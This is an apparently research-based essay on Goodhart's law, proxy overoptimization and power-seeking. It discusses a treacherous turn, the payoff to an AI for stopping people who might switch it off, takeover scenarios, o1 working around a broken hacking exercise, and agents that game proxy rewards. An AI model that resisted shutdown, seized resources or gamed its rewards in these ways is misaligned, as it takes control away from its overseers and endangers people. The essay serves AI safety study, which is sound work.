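*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether the score and the goal stay correlated among the highest-scoring options. Further optimization is useless in the weak form of the law, where this correlation falls to about zero, and makes things worse in the strong form, where it becomes negative.

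If a goal is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal's expected value rises as optimization increases and then stays level, which is the weak form. If errors instead follow a power law such as $1/x^3$, the expected value rises, drops sharply and ends up back at 0.5, the goal's average without any optimization.

The correlation becomes negative because poor options that reach a given score threshold overshoot it by more, on average, than good ones. A poor option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the average amount by which errors exceed a level is proportional to that level. The very highest scores then tend to belong to the poorer options.

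El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even mild selection on a good proxy may be risky. By their rough rule, a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 becomes risky once people select more strictly than the top 14%, or about 3 bits. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But this rule applies to goals with a maximum. When goal and error both follow power laws, the risk can begin much later, at about 22 bits in one of their examples, which has a correlation above 0.99999.

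### When "catastrophic" means that nothing improves

Thomas and Kwa call the return to average "catastrophic Goodhart". In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one reader objected that an outcome no worse than the starting point isn't very bad, and warned that an AI company could take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. One of the authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill when it learns a new one, and added that extremal Goodhart is more important overall.

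If error and true utility are independent, selecting for a high score can never push expected true utility below its average, even when errors are heavy-tailed. To see why, suppose the error has some fixed value $x$. An option passes the threshold $t$ if its true utility is at least $t - x$, so the test removes only the options with the lowest true utility, which cannot lower the average. This holds for every $x$, so it holds overall.

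How reassuring this is depends on what the average option does. Most random messages do nothing, but if the options are random plans that a powerful system could carry out, the average plan might be terrible, which would make a return to average terrible too. The author similarly replies that a superintelligent system's average behaviour might put the world in a random and irreversible state.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses "catastrophic" for something much worse. It calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the level of an agent that acts without any information about its environment and the lower level of one that understands its environment and skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective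 may rearrange the world. On this definition, only a competent system can cause a catastrophe, and the outcome is far worse than if it had acted at random.

### The link that makes harm grow

Regressional Goodhart causes growing harm only if options tend to do more damage the more the proxy overrates them.

Suppose the transport system plans tunnels from a soil survey that sometimes records soft ground as firm. Tunnels look cheapest where the survey is most wrong, because the plan leaves out the supports that soft ground needs. A stronger search for cheap routes finds more of these places, and the softer the ground, the more houses above the tunnel sink or collapse. The system has no information about the houses and would choose the same route if they were empty, so the harm is accidental.

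The size of the harm depends on the tail of the error distribution as well as on the link between error and damage. Suppose each unit of error does half a unit of damage, so that true utility is $V - X/2$ instead of $V$. With bell-curve errors, an option that scores 10 has an expected $V$ of 5 and an expected error of 5, so people still gain 2.5 on average. With the faults in the table, options that score above 10 have an average error of about 20 and do about 10 units of damage on average. Options that score above 100 do about 100 units.

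Leaving damage out of the proxy doesn't create this link automatically. If the score is the travel time saved, $B$, and true utility is $B - D$, where $D$ is damage that the score ignores, then the error is exactly $D$. But the search selects only for $B$, so damage that is independent of $B$, like the confusing signs, stays as common as before, however heavy its tail. (Thomas and Kwa's theorem doesn't cover this case, because here the error is part of true utility and so can't be independent of it.)

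The link can also be very hard to detect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same spread for every value of the goal, so error and goal are uncorrelated. But the error has a slightly heavier tail for worse options. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal falls without limit, because the worst options are the most likely to have enormous errors. A developer who measured the average error and its spread separately for good and bad options would find no difference.

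Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two other cases. In one, the goal and the error follow bell curves and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises without limit, even though its correlation with the score fades among the top options. They call this "benign". Without this condition, their formula allows harm to grow even with light tails. If the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra unit of score lowers the expected goal by 0.25. But a score that bad would also be negatively correlated with the goal in an ordinary sample, so a developer could detect the problem.

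In the other case, the goal value is never negative and averages 1, and options with low goal values tend to have large, heavy-tailed errors. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal value falls towards zero. Optimization is then worse than choosing at random, but the loss is bounded because the goal value can't go below zero. The expected goal value also falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when error and goal value depend on each other.

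Smaller errors aren't always safer either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where utility follows a bell curve, and scores are noisy for ordinary options (those within one standard deviation of average) but exact for the rest. Very high scores then nearly always come from ordinary options with large positive errors, and expected true utility stops rising. They give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because options at the top of the ordinary range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. If scores were equally noisy for every option, expected true utility would keep rising, because the best options would sometimes have large positive errors too.

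### The tails of real side effects

Real accidents vary enormously in size. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, while most industrial accidents kill nobody. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while most software faults affect few users. These examples are consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution, but a handful of famous disasters can't establish its shape. The largest events affect the estimate most, and we have the least data on them.

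Even a complete accident record wouldn't show whether the theorems apply. The theorems concern the errors in a score across all the options an optimizer might choose. An accident record covers only the options people did choose, and it lists the damage rather than the errors in the score. The record could show that software failures have a heavy tail without showing whether designs that score well fail more often or more severely.

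There are indirect reasons to expect heavy-tailed errors in some settings. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite research finding such distributions in language, networks and economics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect that errors become heavy-tailed when an algorithm changes the environment it will later face.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system whose proxy underestimates how strongly content will change what users want. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while the best version for users scores 56,539. They say the example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that optimizing a proxy with a fairly high correlation can lead to an option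 that is terrible for users.

Real errors also have a maximum, whereas the theorems describe what happens as scores rise without limit. If no fault in the table's example could add more than 50 to the score, a score above 60 would require a true utility above 10, and the highest-scoring options would be excellent again. But reaching a score of 50 takes about 21 bits, so the maximum wouldn't help an optimizer that stopped between 15 and 21 bits, which would choose mostly faulty options.

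Even when side effects are unrelated to the score, a heavy tail makes wider use of a system more dangerous. If the chance that a single use causes more than $x$ units of damage is $1/x^2$, then using the system a hundred times as often typically makes the worst accident ten times as large.

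## When people become obstacles or useful material

So far, the optimizer has harmed people without taking them into account. A stronger optimizer with the same objective may start to treat people as obstacles or useful material, and the harm it then does is no longer accidental.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's story about a system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because testing compounds on everybody at once is the fastest way to find a cure. A weaker system with the same goal might only screen compounds on a computer, and its worst harm would probably be a drug with unexpected side effects. The tumours are useful in the sense defined at the start, since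 the plan would fail without them.

People can become useful or inconvenient to an AI system for similar reasons across almost any goal it might have. Money, energy and computing power help with most goals, and people own them. People can also switch a system off. A capable enough system can learn both facts even if its developers never gave it any data about people.

A small calculation shows how suddenly the change can come. Suppose that finishing its work is worth $V$ to the system, that people will stop it with probability $p$, and that preventing them would cost it $c$, including the risk that the attempt fails. Acting against people then pays if

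$$pV > c.$$

With $V = 100$ and $p = 5\%$, acting against people gains the system up to 5. If doing so also loses it 20, the system leaves them alone. If the system becomes more capable and that loss falls to 2, it acts, even though its objective hasn't changed. Its earlier behaviour may have given no warning.

More power can also remove this motive. If people have only a 0.1% chance of stopping the system, preventing them is worth only 0.1, so it isn't worthwhile even if the system would lose only 2 by doing it. The motive may therefore be strongest in systems that can act against people but that people could still stop. The value of people's land and energy doesn't depend on $p$, so the motive to take them can remain after people are no longer a threat.

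### A science system that starts to study people

In February 2021, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed AI systems that do science and engineering with as little information about people as possible. Shah thought the best reason to trust such a system was that it couldn't carry out a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can get away with acting against people. It would need a model of the people it had to fool. He mostly accepted this argument for a system somewhat smarter than humans. He rated the science-only approach as less risky than training a system to imitate how people break down and solve problems.

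Shah reversed his ranking for arbitrarily high intelligence, where he found the science-only system far more frightening. If it has goals, it may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could do so very quickly and then carry out the treacherous turn. With the other approach, developers could at least hope they had already given the system a real motivation to help.

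Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to scale such a system forever, only until it was capable enough to reach some safer position. As a deliberately silly example, he suggested turning Jupiter into a supercomputer, inventing a way to scan brains, and running a vast organization of simulated people who could work on the remaining problems. He admitted that even this might take intelligence far above the human level, and that the plan only postpones the problem of human values.

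His reply works only if a system becomes useful enough before it begins to study people. Neither of them had a good way to estimate when each of these would happen.

Garrabrant also thought it would be very hard to look inside a system that models people and tell whether it was using the model honestly or to manipulate them. It seemed much easier to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, so developers could treat any sign of human modelling as a warning. That might catch the change Shah was worried about. But a listener pointed out that a system might reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running it, without any information that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that such reasoning was already scary, and he wasn't sure that a very powerful system could work without it.

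Shah remained sceptical because, after accounting for the chance that each plan would work at all, he thought the science-only approach was over a hundred times less likely to succeed than the alternative.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Shah's worry is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals. Its best-known proponents are Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates, including staying in operation, keeping one's current goals, and gaining resources and information. A machine that makes paperclips will make fewer if someone switches it off or gives it the goal of reducing the number of paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both, even though its own goal has nothing to do with people.

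Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the idea precise in 2021. In Thorstad's summary of their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count. They define the agent's power in a state as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

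where $V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward it can collect from there by acting optimally, and the average runs over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts the current reward because power concerns the future, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where it then stays. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 when shut down and 0.75 in the hall, because the best of the three rooms has an average reward of 0.75. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms and the shutdown state in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, a patient agent does better by staying on.

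Turner and colleagues prove two general versions of this:

1. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state gives at least as much power under most reward functions.
2. If two actions lead to separate regions, and one region's futures include a relabelled copy of the other's, then moving to the region with more futures tends to be optimal.

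"Most" here means that at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one. Both results hold for every discount rate below 1. The claim that matters most for people, that agents which care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, is only a conjecture.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad thinks the theorems are a long way from showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown is not enough, because an argument for catastrophe has to show that a system would want power so much that it would accept humanity's permanent loss of control.

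He also objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. With 1,000 such states and the same three rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 99.7% of shuffles. If most agents would go there, designers could solve the problem by offering them Dreamland. If an intelligent agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states doesn't predict its behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

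The objection seems right about counting, but the paperclip machine has a simpler reason to avoid shutdown. It can't make paperclips when it's off, and it can't make them in Dreamland either. So the objection weakens the theorems more than the idea they were meant to formalize.

Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards doesn't reveal much about the agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even if it would have acted differently with its values rearranged. The shuffles matter only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values, and developers don't choose goals at random. In an earlier version of his critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad calls this neglect of design choices "designer neutrality".

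The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a narrower result than Turner and colleagues. On Thorstad's account, Gallow finds that if we assume almost nothing about how people design agents, only a few tendencies are convergent, such as keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Disempowering people doesn't obviously keep options open, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns that power is trivially useful under some definitions, such as the ability to pursue your ends without cost.

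An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) is closer to accidental harm. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximize its total utility. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it prefers to drain it whenever it can get more from the resources elsewhere. This resembles the theorem on unmentioned features, except that the agent in this model can also invest resources to gain more. Thorstad objects that the model assumes the agent's indifference, which is what needs to be established.

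For the systems discussed here, that assumption is partly true by definition. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank depend on information about other people and on caring about them. He points out that language models show a good deal of moral understanding. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system without models of humans lacks this understanding. Leaving out information about people makes it harder for a system to manipulate them, but it also removes one possible source of restraint.

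### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right about instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and has some preferences, but we know nothing else about those preferences. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one situation offers every distribution that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra range extends in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

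Gallow's objection that results like these are trivial has some force, and Tarsney concedes that they are elementary. He replies that they also show an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and an agent values them at 1, 0.5 and 0. If all three are equally likely, it expects 0.5. With full control it can choose A and get 1, so it would accept almost a 50% risk of C, the worst outcome, for the chance of control. An agent that assigned these values in a different order, with C highest, would accept the same risk of its own worst outcome.

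Real choices are rarely so clean, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that simply counting possibilities can then fail to predict anything. In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries:

| Path | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
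| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a mirror image of the upper lottery plus an extra option. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so if we know nothing about its preferences, the extra option doesn't make going down any more likely.

The exception is an agent with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can do everything a weaker agent can, which leaves few trade-offs to make prediction difficult. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for such agents. If he's right, the tendency to seek power is easier to predict in the most capable systems, and the argument from indifference depends on those systems continuing to ignore people.

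Tarsney says this partly vindicates one premise in the case for catastrophe. He is unsure how much weight the whole case deserves, because developers may be able to train these tendencies away.

### What it would cost to leave people alone

Even a system that takes over the world might not bother to kill anyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers this possibility in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He starts from Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", and gives several reasons why a superintelligence that was truly indifferent to people would kill them:

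- It could burn plants, animals and people for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.
- It could surround the Sun with collectors, and Earth would freeze.
- People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them looks easier than guarding against whatever they build.

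In the first case, people are useful material, and in the third they are obstacles. Only the freezing is accidental, because the collectors would work just as well if people survived in the dark. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth needs so little of the Sun's output. Earth occupies about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap in the solar collectors would mean giving up that share of the energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he's rich. He would spend it only on something he wanted,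 and by the same reasoning a superintelligence would spare Earth only if it wanted to.

Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to keep their sunlight by trading for it. Comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but not that a worker always produces more than it costs to keep that worker alive. Many horses died after cars replaced them because their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

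Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a reply to Soares that killing people would gain a system only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. He argued that even a very weak preference about whether people live would outweigh such small gains. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on many things, including preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well.

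Christiano thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, as opposed to 99%. He expected the deaths to come mainly from conflict. Rival systems might grab resources to win a war with each other, or a fairly weak system might kill people because it had no safer way to stop them from resisting. He also thought a system might have other preferences that happened to be bad for people. He thought a completely indifferent system could kill people while gathering resources, but that this was less likely than any of the other scenarios. If he's right, the largest danger is harm that is useful to the system, and the danger from accidental harm is smaller than Soares's argument suggests.

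### Whether a system would care at all

The two sides are closer than they may look. Let $w$ be the share of its resources that a system would give up to keep people alive, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share that sparing them costs. The system spares people if

$$w > \varepsilon.$$

Christiano puts $\varepsilon$ at about a billionth or less, and Yudkowsky's figure for the gap in the collectors is similar. But if $w$ is exactly zero, the system won't give up any resources to spare people. Soares said in the discussion that his argument covered only this case. They differ mainly on whether a powerful system that people failed to align would still care about them a tiny amount, in a way that kept them alive.

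Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of concern for people would be enough. In an interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), he argues that producing it is nearly as hard as producing full concern, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only a small fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11. His and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a similar argument. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, names two central points: nearly every problem has a more efficient solution than one that involves humans, and an AI system probably won't care about people at all.

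Another page of the supplement, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, considers a system that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The system might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity destroys itself the first time someone wishes for its destruction. It might copy everyone into a simulation that one person ends up ruling forever, or build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals. The page argues that other preferences would distort any small concern for people, and that only a narrow range of concern leads to a good future.

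This argument gives stronger reason to think that people wouldn't flourish than that they would all die. Some of the futures on the list are miserable but contain living people. Leaving existing creatures alone also seems much simpler than understanding everything they value, so the Windows comparison may exaggerate how much a system would need in order to spare them. However, Christiano has no example of a very powerful system that cares slightly about people. He relies on the many different ways such a preference could arise, and on how slight it could be and still be enough to spare people.

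Evidence from present systems doesn't settle the matter. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can produce good moral reasons, but the supplement argues that kind behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system would do with far more options. Christiano's hope and Thorstad's also apply more naturally to systems that have learned from people, because a science system kept away from human data has fewer ways to pick up even a slight concern for people.

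### Systems without lasting goals or the means to pursue them

Some very strong optimizers have no use for people's resources. A Go program's objective concerns a board, and its moves affect nothing else, so acquiring a power station would not help it win. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a similar case from Shah and Garrabrant's discussion. Neither system needs good values to avoid treating people as obstacles or useful material.

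A short time horizon can have much the same effect. Suppose seizing resources would bring a gain only after 100 days. If a system values each day's reward at 90% of the previous day's, it discounts that gain to about 1/38,000 of its full value. At 99.9% per day, the gain keeps about 90% of its value. A system that gives no weight to results after its task ends has even less reason to seek power, unless power would help it finish the task.

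But people want systems for larger jobs. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, accept that a system can write fairly simple code and be safe, but argue that research on the scale of curing cancer requires a system to pursue outcomes. Because nobody can list the steps in advance, the system has to work them out and get past obstacles it has never met. This is plausible, though it doesn't show that one system must do the whole job. People could set each narrow task themselves, but the work would be slower.

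Companies earn more from systems that persist when a problem is hard, and Yudkowsky thinks training for hard problems teaches persistence in general. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control program, used it to launch a new copy of the target, and had that copy print the answer. The task was artificial and the model harmed nobody, but it worked around a failure that should have ended the exercise.

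A system without goals can still be dangerous if people carry out its plans. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. It predicts that if someone picked a random plan from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technology, such as a fast-running emulation of a human brain, executing it would very probably kill everyone. A system trained on human engineering wouldn't choose at random from that set, so the prediction doesn't apply to it directly. But the argument does give a reason not to fully exempt systems that only give advice. Such a system has no reason to remove people who stand in its way, but those who carried out its plan could still use up what people need to live.

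## What has been measured as optimization and capability rise

To measure whether harm grows with optimization, researchers need to know each result's score on the proxy and its true value to people. The optimizer already calculates the score, but finding the true value usually means asking people, and a reliable curve requires many of their judgements.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores from this "gold reward model" as the truth, which let them track "true reward", their stand-in for true utility, well past the point where more optimization stopped helping.

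### A curve that rises and then falls

The gold model had six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It marked the better one in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary written requests. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all were smaller than the gold model and imitated it imperfectly.

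They then optimized a language model against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, in many small steps, so that it tends to write answers that score well. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, and wrote $d$ for its square root. The gold scores fitted two formulas closely:

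$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

True reward starts at zero in both. The constant $\alpha$ determines how fast it rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon it turns and falls. For best-of-$n$, true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. (The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

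With best-of-$n$, optimization has to go far past the peak before people would have been better off without it. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the first formula would put the return to the starting level at about 50 billion. Nobody will draw 50 billion answers to one request, but reinforcement learning can optimize as far without drawing that many.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, or about 16 bits of optimization, and the formula predicted the new results well.

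### What moved the peak

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so true reward fell later and more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Both results suggest that developers can delay the fall in true reward by building a better proxy.

The size of the optimizer mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but it didn't exploit the proxy more. This is evidence against the idea that a bigger system must do more damage with the same proxy, though it comes from only two model sizes.

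As in the earlier example, independent bell-curve errors alone would have left true reward rising. It fell, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, for example, the proxy would give long answers high scores no matter how long they were, and optimization would produce answers much longer than any the proxy had been trained on. The fitted formulas put no limit on the loss of true reward, but nobody has tested them at extreme distances.

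They also warn against extrapolating the formulas to stronger systems. Their language models couldn't deliberately work against the reward model, and the trends could break if later models can. This limitation is almost an advantage for studying accidental harm, because the rise and fall occurred without an adversary. But the only damage was worse answers, and the proxy was itself a model of preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm to bystanders.

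### Successors from 2024 to 2026

Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the human ones in the dataset. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. An adjustment that discouraged long answers didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

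Developers can also collect fresh human judgements as they go and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model and the same constants:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

The extra term, $\beta d \ln k$, is the gain from retraining. Taken literally, the formula makes both the highest achievable reward and the distance at which it occurs $k$ times as large, so enough retraining could raise true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of stages. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows overoptimization but that each round brings less improvement than the one before.

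The shape of the curve also varies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that select among a model's answers without retraining it. Depending on the conditions, true reward could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect proxy needn't cause a decline. For example, if a proxy rates every answer exactly 5 points too high, choosing the highest-scoring answer still gives the best one.

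*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect, so developers have no formula for how many judgements they need.

A recent example is much less gentle than Gao's curves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to reason about legal questions with a flawed reward, and compared checkpoints on 84 questions that weren't used in training:

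| Training step (of 476) | Divergence from the original model | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The drop in the table is 14 questions, so it could partly be luck. The comparison before and after all of the training is more convincing. Of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

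Accuracy fell here at a divergence of less than a hundredth of a nat, while Gao's longest best-of-$n$ experiment reached about 10 nats. A well-aimed change can evidently do a lot of damage at a very small divergence. Gao and colleagues had warned of this, and concluded that divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods of optimization. So a developer can't assume that a divergence that was safe for one system will be safe for another.

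### Sudden drops as agents get stronger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine proxy rewards across four simulated worlds and trained agents of different sizes on each. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Setting | How the proxy differed from the goal | Did true reward fall with size? | Was the fall sudden? |
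|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
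| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | No | |
| Blood sugar | Health risk in place of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The most useful case for the question of accidental harm is the one where the agent was rewarded for average speed instead of commuting time. The agent controlled some of the cars trying to join a motorway from a slip road. It received only the positions and speeds of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. Neither its data nor its reward included anything about passengers.

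Small agents joined the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and stayed there, which scores well because it raises the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second if a twentieth stays off the motorway, and all 20 travel at 28 if it joins. Stopping the twentieth car raises the average from 28 to 28.5, even with that car counted at zero, but its passengers never reach their destination.

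This is accidental harm by the definitions used here, since the agent would have scored just as well if the stationary car had been empty. The argument from indifference predicts that a system with no information about people will harm them at a constant rate, but in this experiment the harm got worse with capability. Small agents apparently couldn't find the strategy, and once an agent was large enough to find it, true reward dropped immediately.

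True reward could also fall when agents gained capability in ways other than size. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, its proxy reward hardly changed but its true reward fell. In the video game, larger agents had not lowered true reward, but longer training with one of the proxies eventually did. In the epidemic simulation, more accurate test results slightly lowered true reward.

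The word "fall" covers quite different outcomes, however. Larger agents in the blood-sugar simulation gave patients more insulin and reduced their risk of a dangerous episode. Pan and colleagues counted this as a loss for a patient who cares mainly about money, using prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for a hospital visit. At those prices, extra insulin costs more than it saves if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 units, though many patients would still want it. In the epidemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The loss there was that the public might object to rules imposed before many people were visibly ill.

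One of the video-game proxies turned out well. It rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents survived longer and so scored more points in the ordinary game too. (Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which also kept it alive.)

Sudden drops are a serious problem for anyone who plans to watch for trouble and react. Most proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so a developer who checked that correlation would usually have found nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. Their best result was 89%, on a measure where guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

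### How often the fall occurs

Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be faulty, so five falls out of nine isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, drew proxies at random instead. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids, branching trees and networks with up to 512 states, and picked two random reward functions for each, one of which served as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some very close to the true reward and some far from it.

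They then raised the optimization pressure on each proxy step by step. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting falls of any size, including some that hardly mattered. In the rest, it was as high at maximum pressure as at any earlier point.

This is probably the best evidence that overoptimization is neither rare nor inevitable. But the figure can't be used as a probability for real systems, because it depends on how the experimenters sampled their worlds and rewards. People don't choose proxies at random, and what they care about isn't assigned at random to squares on a grid.

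### Why the direction changes at a boundary

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the fall geometrically. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Each possible behaviour is then a point in a flat-sided region, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. An agent that increases its proxy reward as fast as possible moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then slides along that side.

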